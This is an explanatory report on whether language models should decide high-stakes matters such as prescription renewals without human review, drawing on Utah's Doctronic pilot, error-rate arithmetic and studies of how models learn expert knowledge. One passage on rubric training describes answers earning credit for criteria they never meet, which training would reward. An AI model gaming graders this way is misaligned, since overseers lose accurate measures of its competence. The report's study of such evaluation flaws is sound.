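# Human Review or Full Automation in High-Stakes Decisions by Language Models

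## What it means to remove the human from a decision

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft or make decisions about prescriptions, diagnoses, insurance claims and job applications. Often a person still checks the model's work before a decision takes effect. Full automation removes that check, so the model's decision takes effect without a person looking at that case first. Whether this is safe when a mistake could badly hurt someone depends on how often the model errs and how much the human check was helping.

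A 38-year-old woman who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure tablet, might ask an online service for a renewal when she has a week's supply left and no refills. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, describes how one such service works. She proves her identity and photographs the label on her old bottle. The software matches her name to the label, reads the drug and dose, and checks Surescripts, a source of pharmacy dispensing records, for a newer prescription. It then asks her what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. Finally, it either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case, meaning that it passes the decision to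 a physician.

Suppose it wrongly approves. The woman is newly pregnant, no question revealed this, and lisinopril can injure or kill a developing fetus. A dispensing record may not show a recent pregnancy, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

### Four ways to arrange the check

Under prior review, a physician reads the file and the proposed renewal before the pharmacy receives anything, as the Utah agreement requires for the first 250 patients. If the physician notices that nobody asked a 38-year-old woman about pregnancy, one phone call can resolve the question before she takes any tablets from the new supply. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, regards this as the stage where oversight can matter most. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025)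 explains that a person can still step in before the output takes effect. However, every patient has to wait for a physician, including those whose renewal was fine.

In retrospective review, the prescription goes out at once and a physician reads every case afterwards. The agreement provides for this with the next 1,000 patients. The physician has the same file and the same chance of spotting the missing question, but can now only limit the damage, which depends on the delay. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes a newer Utah pilot, for acne creams, in which physicians review cases weekly during this stage. A weekly schedule would catch the lisinopril error before the patient had taken most of a 90-day supply.

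With a sample audit, a person checks only a random share of decided cases. The Utah agreement eventually moves to this arrangement, with a monthly review of 5–10% of renewals. A physician then has at most a one in ten chance of reviewing this woman's file, and she may have finished a 30-day supply by that time. An audit mostly protects later patients. It is a reasonable way to find faults that repeat, but it will probably miss a fault that happens only once. If the software makes the same omission with ten women in a month, a 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% sample has about a 40% chance.

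The last arrangement is full automation with no scheduled check. The pharmacist could still stop the error by querying the order, and under the Utah agreement pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician. The patient might also ask for a physician. But nobody has the job of reviewing the decision. Only prior review has a person look at the decision before it takes effect, so retrospective review and sample audits are, strictly, also full automation with a later check added.

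*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a paper on programs that write and run code, distinguishes three levels of human involvement. A human "in the loop" approves every consequential action before it runs, which is prior review. A human "on the loop" watches alerts and intervenes in exceptions. When the human is "out of the loop", the program acts alone apart from occasional guidance. The last two fit medicine less well, because a wrong renewal may trigger no alert.

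### How the same model can advise or decide

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until it predicts well how a passage continues. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. After this initial training, developers train the model further so that it usually answers questions helpfully.

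In a typical decision system, ordinary software combines the instructions, the relevant guidelines, the details from the bottle, the dispensing record and the patient's answers into one long text. The model continues that text, perhaps with a paragraph of reasoning and then a single word such as "renew" or "escalate". Its only information about the patient is in the text it receives. Training may have taught it that a woman of 38 could be pregnant, but whether this woman is pregnant has to come from the file or from a question.

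When a language model outputs the word "renew", other software can show it on a physician's screen or send an order to the pharmacy. The model does the same thing in both cases, so an organisation can move it from adviser to decider without retraining it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution for this sort of reason. Here the prediction is that lisinopril still suits the patient, the recommendation is to renew it, the decision is the authorisation, and the execution is the order arriving at the pharmacy.

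The human can also be removed by accident. EDPS argues that if a reviewer accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person is formally responsible for the decision. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking is called automation bias. EDPS gives the example of a risk-scoring tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the score.

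### What makes a decision high-stakes

A high-stakes decision is one where an error can seriously harm a person's health, liberty, income or rights, or where the result is hard to undo. Serious harm is often irreversible, but not always. A bank that wrongly blocks a large payment may cause real trouble for a day and then release the money, whereas an injury to a fetus is permanent. Engineers who design software agents give reversibility a lot of weight. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists high-stakes or irreversible actions as a reason to pause for a person, and *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* places the human checkpoint at the irreversible step and not at routine ones.

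It also matters who bears the harm. A programmer who runs an agent on his own files has chosen the risk and will notice the damage. A patient, a job applicant or a benefit claimant usually did not choose the system, and as EDPS points out, people may not know that an automated system is deciding about them. That makes it hard for them to catch a mistake. The organisation that saves money by dropping the review bears only part of the harm when the system goes wrong.

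Renewing a blood-pressure prescription is high-stakes by this test, because the definition depends on the worst an error *can* do, even if most renewals are uneventful. Doctronic's proposal to the state describes routine refills as lower-risk encounters. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), in a letter asking the state to suspend the programme, maintains that each refill requires a fresh clinical assessment of doses, side effects and interactions. They differ partly because Doctronic is describing the typical renewal and the Board is describing the worst one.

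### Counting errors in 100 cases

Arguments about human review go wrong when people answer a question about one number with a different number. The table shows 100 hypothetical renewal requests. The model decides each one, a physician reviews the decision, and an expert panel later establishes the right answer.

| | Reviewer keeps the decision | Reviewer changes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model was right | 87 | 3 | 90 |
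| Model was wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

- **Error rate**, the share of cases in which the decision is wrong by a stated standard: 10 of 100 for the model alone, or 10%.
- **Catch rate**, the share of the model's errors that the reviewer corrects: 6 of 10, or 60%.
- **False override rate**, the share of the model's correct decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones: 3 of 90, or about 3.3%.
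- **Agreement rate**, the share of cases in which reviewer and model reach the same decision, right or not: 91 of 100, or 91%.

After review, 7 decisions are wrong, 4 because the physician missed the model's error and 3 because the physician overrode a correct decision. If *e* is the model's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, the error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review reduces errors only when *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, which for this physician means a model error rate above about 5.3%. If the model's error rate were 2%, review by the same physician would raise it to about 4%.

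That arithmetic gives every error the same weight, but some errors do more harm than others. If the physician catches dangerous prescriptions and introduces short delays, the review may be well worth having even when it increases the total number of errors.

The agreement rate is the easiest of the four to collect and the least informative. A physician who approves everything unread has an agreement rate of 100% and a catch rate of zero. Yet much of the available evidence measures agreement, and Utah requires Doctronic to report it every month. The company's own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, cited in its proposal to the state, found that the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the clinician's answer is not a reliable standard of truth. When experts reviewed the cases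 with mismatched diagnoses, they judged the system's answer better in 36.1% of them.

### The case for removing people

Supporters of full automation base their case on the models' abilities. Training on medical text has given models a good deal of expert knowledge, and on some tests they match or beat experts. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an essay in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, argues that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform humans who have access to those same systems. If that held in the clinic, human review would make decisions worse. The essay concedes that such studies do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice, and that many of the participants had never used an advanced system before. There is also evidence that the combination can help. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomized study of 101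 physicians, those with an AI chat interface performed better than those with conventional resources. This result is a good argument for giving physicians a model, but it does not show whether the physicians improved on what the model would have done alone.

Cost and access are other possible reasons to remove the human. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic charges $4 for a prescription renewal in Utah. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page about three months into the pilot, mentions around-the-clock availability as a benefit, though the Office then had only anecdotes and no robust evidence of benefit. Patients who can't get a fast renewal can run out of medication, and new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The Office's memorandum cites an estimate that associates missed medication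 with around 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. That figure covers missed medication in general, so quicker renewals would prevent only some of those deaths.

Another claim is that reviewers add little. The same memorandum says that in ordinary primary care a covering clinician often approves refills from a queue, with limited attention to each patient's recent tests or changes in health, though it admits that national data are thin. On this view, the model should be compared with a tired doctor who has forty requests to clear. EDPS, which wants oversight made more effective rather than reduced, agrees that just adding a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes.

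### The case for keeping them

The opposing argument is that a system with good average results can still perform poorly in some kinds of cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) first compared an AI system's recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 patients had received for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The recommendations improved on the original decisions overall, but the system performed significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex decisions with the system's advice. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the system would have produced it 31.8% of the time. Their review was therefore a large improvement over following the system in cases where it was weak. They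 still chose a less than optimal treatment in over two-fifths of decisions, and the experiment cannot show how they would behave after reviewing dozens of routine cases in a day.

A second worry is that the file may lack information the decision depends on. Besides pregnancy, the Utah memorandum lists laboratory results, blood-pressure trends, new kidney disease and notes from a recent hospital stay as things a dispensing record may not show. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News, in *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, that patients at a renewal visit mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician works out whether the drug caused it. This is a strong argument for involving a person who sees the patient or can open the full medical record, but a much weaker one for adding a reviewer who reads only the text the model read. That reviewer can notice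 that a question was not asked but does not have the answer either.

Lastly, someone should be accountable for the result. In the acne pilot, each prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it, which keeps the form of professional responsibility without the judgment that normally goes with it. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the *Los Angeles Times* that AI tools practising medicine alone would have to meet the very high standards that apply to humans, and that he doubts they can, HealthDay reported. Evidence of better accuracy could resolve his doubt, but it would not by itself make anyone accountable to the patient.

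### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Part of this dispute is about values, such as how much a delay for many patients should weigh against a severe injury to one. Much of it, though, turns on questions that evidence could answer:

1. How often does the model err on real cases as they arrive, and how does this compare with the people who do the work now, at their normal pace?
2. How severe are its errors, and do they cluster in cases that look routine on paper?
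3. How often is the deciding fact absent from the file, and would the reviewer have any way of finding it?
4. What share of the model's errors do reviewers catch in daily work, and how many correct decisions do they spoil?
5. Can the system recognise the cases that it is likely to get wrong, and escalate those?
6. How much harm does waiting for a reviewer cause, and how much of it would automation actually prevent?
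7. How many checked cases would it take to show that the severe errors are rare enough?

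## How expert knowledge enters a model and what it leaves out

A language model takes in far more professional writing than any person could read, and under some conditions it can outperform every expert it learned from. However, professional work often fails to meet those conditions, and some of what a good decision needs never reached the training data. A common argument for full automation is therefore only partly right. It holds that experts have already supplied their knowledge. In medicine, for example, physicians wrote the textbooks, guidelines and case reports that the model trained on, so having another physician read each decision duplicates what the model already learned.

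### Four routes into the model

A model acquires most of its expert knowledge during its initial training, called pretraining. Suppose a pharmacology textbook warns women to stop taking lisinopril once they know they are pregnant. Training on that sentence adjusts the model's numbers so that "lisinopril" and "pregnant" together make "stop" a more probable next word. Similar sentences adjust the numbers in the same direction. Developers filter out a lot of poor text beforehand, but how strongly the model learns a claim from the remaining text depends largely on how often the claim is repeated.

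Developers also pay experts for demonstrations. A physician writes a good answer to a patient's question, and further training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. The model learns from what the physician wrote that day, which may not be the physician's best work. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built from Chinese online consultations, scored the answers that doctors had given online, then collected new answers from physicians who had ample time and free access to reference works. The comparison suggested that the online answers were a realistic baseline rather than the limit of what physicians can do.

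Copying a better performer can even make a model worse. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), researchers trained a weaker model on a stronger model's successful runs, mixed with some of the weaker model's own, for seven tasks such as payroll auditing and website management. The weaker model's average success rate fell from 78.0% to 63.1%. The researchers suspect that the demonstrations were fine but fitted badly with the software through which the weaker model worked. Training on demonstrations by human experts might turn out differently.

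Writing answers is slow, so experts also rate answers a model has written. At its simplest, an expert picks the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like it. A rubric splits the judgement into separate criteria, each with its own points. For the lisinopril request, a physician might give 8 points for asking about pregnancy and take away 10 for approving without asking. HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, uses rubrics like this. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Its 5,000 conversations come with 48,562 criteria. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases built around clinicians' own queries.

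HealthBench is a test, but developers can use the same kind of rubric to train a model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) did so for medicine and science. Because expert-written rubrics were scarce, the researchers had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that the models which score answers sometimes give credit for a criterion when the required information is missing, which it calls "vacuous credit". For example, an answer could earn the pregnancy points with a paragraph about medication safety that never mentions pregnancy, and training would reward it.

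The remaining route is reinforcement learning with outcomes that a program can check. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. In chess the score comes from the result of the game, and in programming it can come from tests that the code must pass. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) mentions AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and far surpassed earlier champion programs. Human expertise doesn't limit a system trained this way, so this route is the best hope for going beyond current professional knowledge.

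Medicine offers fewer outcomes like that. PhysicianBench, another test that *InclusionMed* describes, has 100 cases across 21 specialties, and some of its checks use a program to inspect the electronic health record after the model has finished. A program can confirm that the model ordered a potassium test, but it is harder to check whether the order was wise, and PhysicianBench uses rubrics to assess the reasoning. Harm from a lisinopril renewal may appear months later, and nobody sees what would have happened if the software had refused it.

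### How far experts agree with each other

Ratings and rubrics depend on the experts' judgement, and experts often disagree. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared a human's work with a model's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

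The 71% agreement is only about 15 percentage points above chance. A grader could prefer the model's work (1), prefer the human's (0) or declare a tie (0.5), and the researchers defined agreement as one minus the difference between two grades. Two people choosing at random among those options would average about 56%. The researchers also showed further experts the tasks that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had lost, and about 23% of the new ratings favoured the model.

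Medical graders do no better at agreeing with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each on whether an answer met one criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. By HealthBench's own measure, agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and agreement between physicians and a model grader fell in the same range. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared how clinicians' rubrics ranked ten AI outputs for the same case. In its later experiments, the typical correlation between two clinicians' rankings was 0.38 to 0.43, which means that, if there are no ties, their rubrics put about 70% of pairs of outputs in the same order.

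How much disagreement between graders matters depends on its cause. If graders make unrelated slips, developers can combine ratings from several graders. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), doing this with physicians' ratings settled most labels. But Borgohain and Mariathas found that a large part of the disagreement they could explain came from missing information. Physicians split in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Most of the disagreement remained unexplained, and since 94.1% of cases had only two graders, a split usually left no majority for a model to learn from.

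*ClinConsensus* (2026) compared 82,500 decisions by two separate groups of physicians and found substantial but uneven agreement. Many of the difficult answers were broadly plausible but omitted a medication restriction or an emergency threshold, details that a prescribing system needs to get right.

### How a model can beat the experts it learned from

Zhang and colleagues used chess, where skill is easy to measure, to test whether a program trained to imitate people could do better than all of them. They trained small language models on games from a public archive, and each model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text gave the moves and the result, but no ratings, rules or picture of the board. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three strengths. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached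 ratings of about 1500. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect roughly three-quarters of the points. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The gains depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random each choice is. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves in proportion to its learned probabilities. At a lower temperature *τ*, the usual method raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to add up to one. If two moves have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 0.1 to about 98% and 2%. The models reached their 1500 ratings at a temperature of 0.001, where they nearly always pick the most probable move.

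The proof starts with *k* experts. Let *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*) be the probability that expert *i* gives answer *y* in situation *x*. If each expert supplies an equal share of the data, a model that fits it perfectly learns the average:

*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*)

If each answer earns a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then at a temperature of 1 the model's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards. An average can't be higher than its highest member, so perfect imitation never beats the best expert. As the temperature approaches zero, the model gives the answer with the largest *f̄*, which is the answer that would win a vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues proved that if this answer earns more on average than the best expert does, then the model also beats the best expert at every temperature below some threshold.

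The same thing can happen with a single expert who knows the right move but sometimes plays at random. The random moves scatter over many possibilities, so the right move keeps the highest probability and a low temperature removes the random ones. This fits the results from the games, where lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and their blunders differ.

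Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its training games were less varied. They found less variety of moves at that level, though they could only measure positions that occur often. They also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

### What a vote can and cannot repair

Suppose five physicians judge the same renewal request, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are right:

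10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

So five physicians with a 30% error rate produce a vote with a 16% error rate, and adding more physicians improves it further.

Now suppose all five learned the same mistaken belief in medical school, and it gives them the wrong answer in 10% of cases. In the other 90%, their answers are still independent and each is still right 70% of the time.

| Physicians voting | Vote is right, independent errors | Vote is right, shared mistake in 10% of cases |
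|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 63% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% |
| 25 | 98% | 88% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | Nearly 90% |

In the affected cases the vote is unanimous and wrong, so adding voters doesn't help. Lowering the temperature doesn't help either, because it strengthens whichever answer is already ahead. A model that learned from these physicians would also be very confident in those cases, so its confidence wouldn't help identify the errors.

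Pooling several models has a similar problem if they trained on much the same text. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five language models as judges of medical answers, in which combining the models' verdicts only slightly improved agreement with clinicians' ratings. Shared errors would explain that result, but there may be other causes.

### Knowledge spread across specialists

Voting is only one way for a model to outperform its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three. The researchers tested them in a world of fictional people and places. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs about this world, wrote the training text. The researchers then asked the trained model to complete facts about the world.

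*Skill denoising* is the vote described above. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right, because the experts' false beliefs were spread over many different answers while their true beliefs were the same.

*Skill selection* works when experts know different things and mostly write about what they know. Lawyers write more about contracts than dentists do, so a model continuing a text about contracts draws mainly on lawyers. Here each simulated expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts, yet with enough experts the model came close to perfect accuracy, provided that they largely kept to their own subjects. For two experts *a* and *b*, the average over all cases of this product has to be positive:

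(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)(*g*ₐ − *g*ᵦ)

Here *r* is how well an expert answers the case, and *g* is the probability that a text about that case came from that expert. The assumption is that whoever knows more about a case also writes more about it. This is reasonable for kidney transplants but doubtful for a common side effect that thousands of worried patients and few pharmacologists discuss online.

*Skill generalization* means combining facts held by different experts. One expert might know where a fictional person was born and another what language people speak there, and the model has to name the person's likely language. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing method. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues used small models, so these figures are weak evidence of how well today's systems do, but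 the experiment shows that a model can sometimes give a right answer that none of its sources contained.

This is a strong reason to think a model can be better than its average source. A renewal system could connect a kidney complication described in one literature with a drug interaction described in another when a busy family doctor would not.

### Where professional work fails the conditions

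Denoising requires errors that are mostly independent, and both denoising and selection require training data that covers the kind of case the model will face. Abreu and colleagues note that people outside a field often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent. Selection avoids this problem by relying on specialists, but specialists share errors too. In 1980 most physicians would have blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. We now know that a bacterium or common painkillers cause most of them. A model trained on the literature of 1980 would have repeated the mistake with great confidence, and so would a physician reviewing its answers. Shared professional error is therefore a weak reason for keeping prior review, since correcting it takes better research.

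Errors in a model's training texts are less likely to cancel out for rare cases, because few texts discuss them. If 10,000 texts discuss a common drug interaction, errors peculiar to individual texts have a good chance of cancelling out. If a rare interaction appears in only two case reports, there is little to offset an error in either. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with cancer guidelines, warns that a model may be worse at noticing outdated knowledge for cancer types, languages and regions that its training data underrepresents. An ordinary reviewer may never have seen the rare case either, so help would have to come from a specialist.

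When a guideline changes, textbooks and articles still contain years of the old advice and almost none of the new. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 questions on which the medical consensus had changed, and all eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 questions from pairs of older and newer guidelines. Each question offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and the outdated advice 15.1%.

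Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually as guidelines got newer, rather than dropping sharply at the cutoff date that developers usually publish for a model's training data. They think this may be because newer guidance appears less often in the training text. If so, a model may not have properly learned a guideline even if it was published a year before the cutoff.

Local rules cause a similar problem, because an answer that is right in most places may be wrong in a particular one. Most American states let an injured person who was partly at fault recover reduced damages, but a few, including Maryland and Virginia, generally bar recovery altogether. A model can learn the exception if enough of its training text ties the rule to the state. But a hospital's own antibiotic policy or an insurer's list of covered drugs may never have been public, so it may be missing from that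 text.

Some skill never gets written down. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is breathing differently from yesterday, or that he answers too quickly when asked about alcohol, and act on it without recording why. Tests tend to miss this too. *GDPval* left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, communication between people or proprietary software. Finding out what the task is also takes up a good part of most professional jobs. *GDPval* also tested instructions shortened to about 42% of their original length, so that the model had to work out where to find data and how to approach the task. GPT-5 did worse with these, and struggled in particular to figure out the context.

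The last gap concerns facts about the individual patient, such as the new pregnancy in the lisinopril case. Experts could not have taken into account a fact that did not exist when they wrote.

### What current documents repair

Developers can fix some of this with retrieval. Before the model answers, ordinary software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. The model can then use the new guideline or the Maryland rule without retraining. Retrieval also helps with a rare disease if someone has written a good paper about it. It is the obvious remedy for outdated knowledge and local rules, and a system that makes high-stakes decisions without it would be hard to defend.

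Letting a model search for information does not always improve its performance. Guan and colleagues tested systems that could search for medical information by themselves, and the effect on their scores ranged from a 3.15% loss to a 14.14% gain. A search may return the wrong document, or the model may misuse the right one.

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes to individual guideline recommendations. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, so the models did not have to search for it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases. Its recommendation was clinically correct in 91.6%, but fully carried over the revised guidance in only 77.9%. Typical faults were leaving out a condition on who should get the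 treatment, or stating the recommendation too strongly or too weakly.

The gap was much wider for a small model, Qwen3-4B. When a guideline had replaced one recommendation with another, the model recognised the replacement in 94.5% of cases but fully adopted it in 41.1%. Telling the model to prioritise the revised evidence reduced outdated advice in its answers from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not significantly improve full adoption.

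An incomplete update is not always dangerous. Two clinicians examined a deliberately unrepresentative sample of 300 answers and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically incorrect. The advice in the other 83 was incomplete but not wrong. A missing qualifier may be a small nuisance to a physician who knows the patient, but leaving out "unless the patient has kidney disease" in a fully automated prescription could do real harm.

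Retrieval can't supply knowledge that nobody wrote down, and it doesn't correct mistakes in the guidelines it returns. It can supply facts about the patient if the system has access to her medical record and somebody entered them. The record might include a pregnancy test from last week, but it won't include a pregnancy she discovered this morning.

### Whether the supply of expert records runs out

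If models take over routine decisions, physicians will write fewer of the records that future models could learn from. Later models may end up training mostly on the decisions of earlier ones.

The chess result shows how this could do damage. If 92 of 100 physicians would renew a certain prescription and 8 would stop to ask about an unusual symptom, a model running at a low temperature renews nearly every time, so its records contain almost no trace of the 8. If later research shows that the 8 were right, a model trained on those records will have few examples to learn from. Voting also stops working, because it needs sources whose errors differ, and records from a single model mostly contain that model's own errors. If Guan and colleagues are right that models learn newer guidance poorly because less text mentions it, having fewer physicians write about how they apply it would make that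 problem worse too.

The limit is probably less serious than this suggests, because much medical knowledge does not come from routine decisions. Vladika and colleagues drew their questions from systematic reviews, which pool the results of many studies, and professional societies write the guidelines. Both reviews and guidelines would continue to be produced even if software renewed every blood-pressure prescription in the country. That would change if automation left fewer physicians with the experience to run trials and write guidelines, but a few automated renewals won't do that.

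Developers can also supplement scarce expert material with synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, but the results so far are mixed. Abreu and colleagues added reworded versions of single facts to their training text, and accuracy on questions that combined knowledge from different experts rose from 34% to 37%. Rewording the combined examples made no difference. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* reports that, in its later experiments, rubrics from a language model matched individual clinicians' rankings slightly better than clinicians matched each other, with typical correlations of 0.42 to 0.46. A model may therefore be able to do some of the grading. But rewording a fact doesn't add a new one, and the model-written criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* still started from reference answers. Synthetic data can help developers get more use out of expert knowledge,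 but whether it can replace that knowledge is much less clear.

Outcome data, unlike more expert opinion, could correct a belief that the whole profession shares, as with the stomach ulcers. Pharmacy, laboratory and hospital records show whether a patient's blood pressure came down and whether she ended up in hospital, and automation would produce a great many cases to learn from. But the records show only what followed the decision actually made. If the software refuses renewals to sicker patients, those patients may do badly because they were sicker, and a naive analysis would blame the refusal. Randomly assigning patients to one of two options would solve this where both are acceptable, but nobody could ethically do so with lisinopril in pregnancy.

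Audits would continue to supply some expert judgement. If a service handles 10,000 renewals a month and physicians check 5–10% of them, as the Utah agreement eventually provides, they review 500 to 1,000 cases a month. That is plenty for common problems. A problem that occurs once in 5,000 renewals would appear in the audit only about once every five to ten months, so an organisation that wants to learn about rare cases should select them deliberately rather than rely on a random sample. It should also have some physicians decide the case before they see the model's answer. Otherwise automation bias can affect their reviews, and the next model would learn the previous model's decisions as if they were physicians' judgements.

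## How often models err when they decide alone

On recent medical tests, language models working alone got about one diagnosis in eight wrong, and their advice could have caused severe harm in 3% to 25% of cases. Physicians given the same cases often did worse. These figures don't carry over directly to a real service, because an error rate depends on which cases the test includes, what counts as a right answer and how much information the model gets. How much the rate matters also depends on how serious the errors are and whom the researchers compare the model with.

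### Emergency diagnosis

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) describes MIRA, a language-model system that works inside a simulated hospital record system. The test cases came from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Every patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. Another language model played the patient and answered questions using only the history in the patient's notes. MIRA could question the patient, order tests, prescribe drugs and schedule operations before committing to a diagnosis. The researchers then compared its diagnosis with the hospital's.

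Two groups of physicians worked through 311 of these cases under the same conditions.

| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 273 | 38 | 12.2% |
| Four board-certified physicians | 243 | 68 | 21.9% |
| Six physicians, four of them still in training | 221 | 90 | 28.9% |

MIRA's lead over both groups is too large to be due to chance. Its planning tool ran on o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, so a system built on a current model might do even better.

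The physicians' error rate is harder to interpret. The system offered 246 separate blood tests and no ready-made panels, and selecting forty tests one by one is tedious for a physician but not for software. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests in the original records, while the board-certified physicians requested 28.3%. The physicians also skipped the physical examination in about 12% of cases, which they would probably not do with a patient in pain in front of them. Some of the gap probably comes from the interface rather than from medical judgement.

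The choice of cases also made the test easier than diagnosing patients in an emergency department. Ferber and colleagues included only patients whose emergency diagnosis matched their main diagnosis at discharge. This makes sense for testing what a doctor could have known on the first day, but it excludes patients whose first diagnosis turned out to be wrong. Both MIRA and the physicians would probably make more errors on unselected emergency patients.

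### How the test changes the error rate

MIRA's accuracy varied a lot between conditions. On the full set of 574 cases it missed 2 of 148 cases of appendicitis, or 1.4%, but got 27.6% of pneumonia cases wrong. The overall error rate is an average weighted by how common each condition is:

*e* = Σ *p*ᵢ*e*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of patients with condition *i* and *e*ᵢ is the error rate for that condition. If 80% of patients had appendicitis and 20% had pneumonia, MIRA's error rate would be about 7%. With the proportions reversed, the same system's error rate would be about 22%. To estimate MIRA's error rate for its own patients, a hospital needs the error rate for each condition and the share of its patients who have each one.

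Measured error rates can depend just as much on what counts as an error. MIRA requested 53.5% of the procedures in the patients' records, compared with 38.3% for the board-certified physicians. If every missing procedure counted as an error, both would look far worse than they do on diagnosis. That standard would be too harsh, since a different treatment is not always wrong, but a system that diagnoses the disease correctly and then fails to request a needed operation has not handled the case well.

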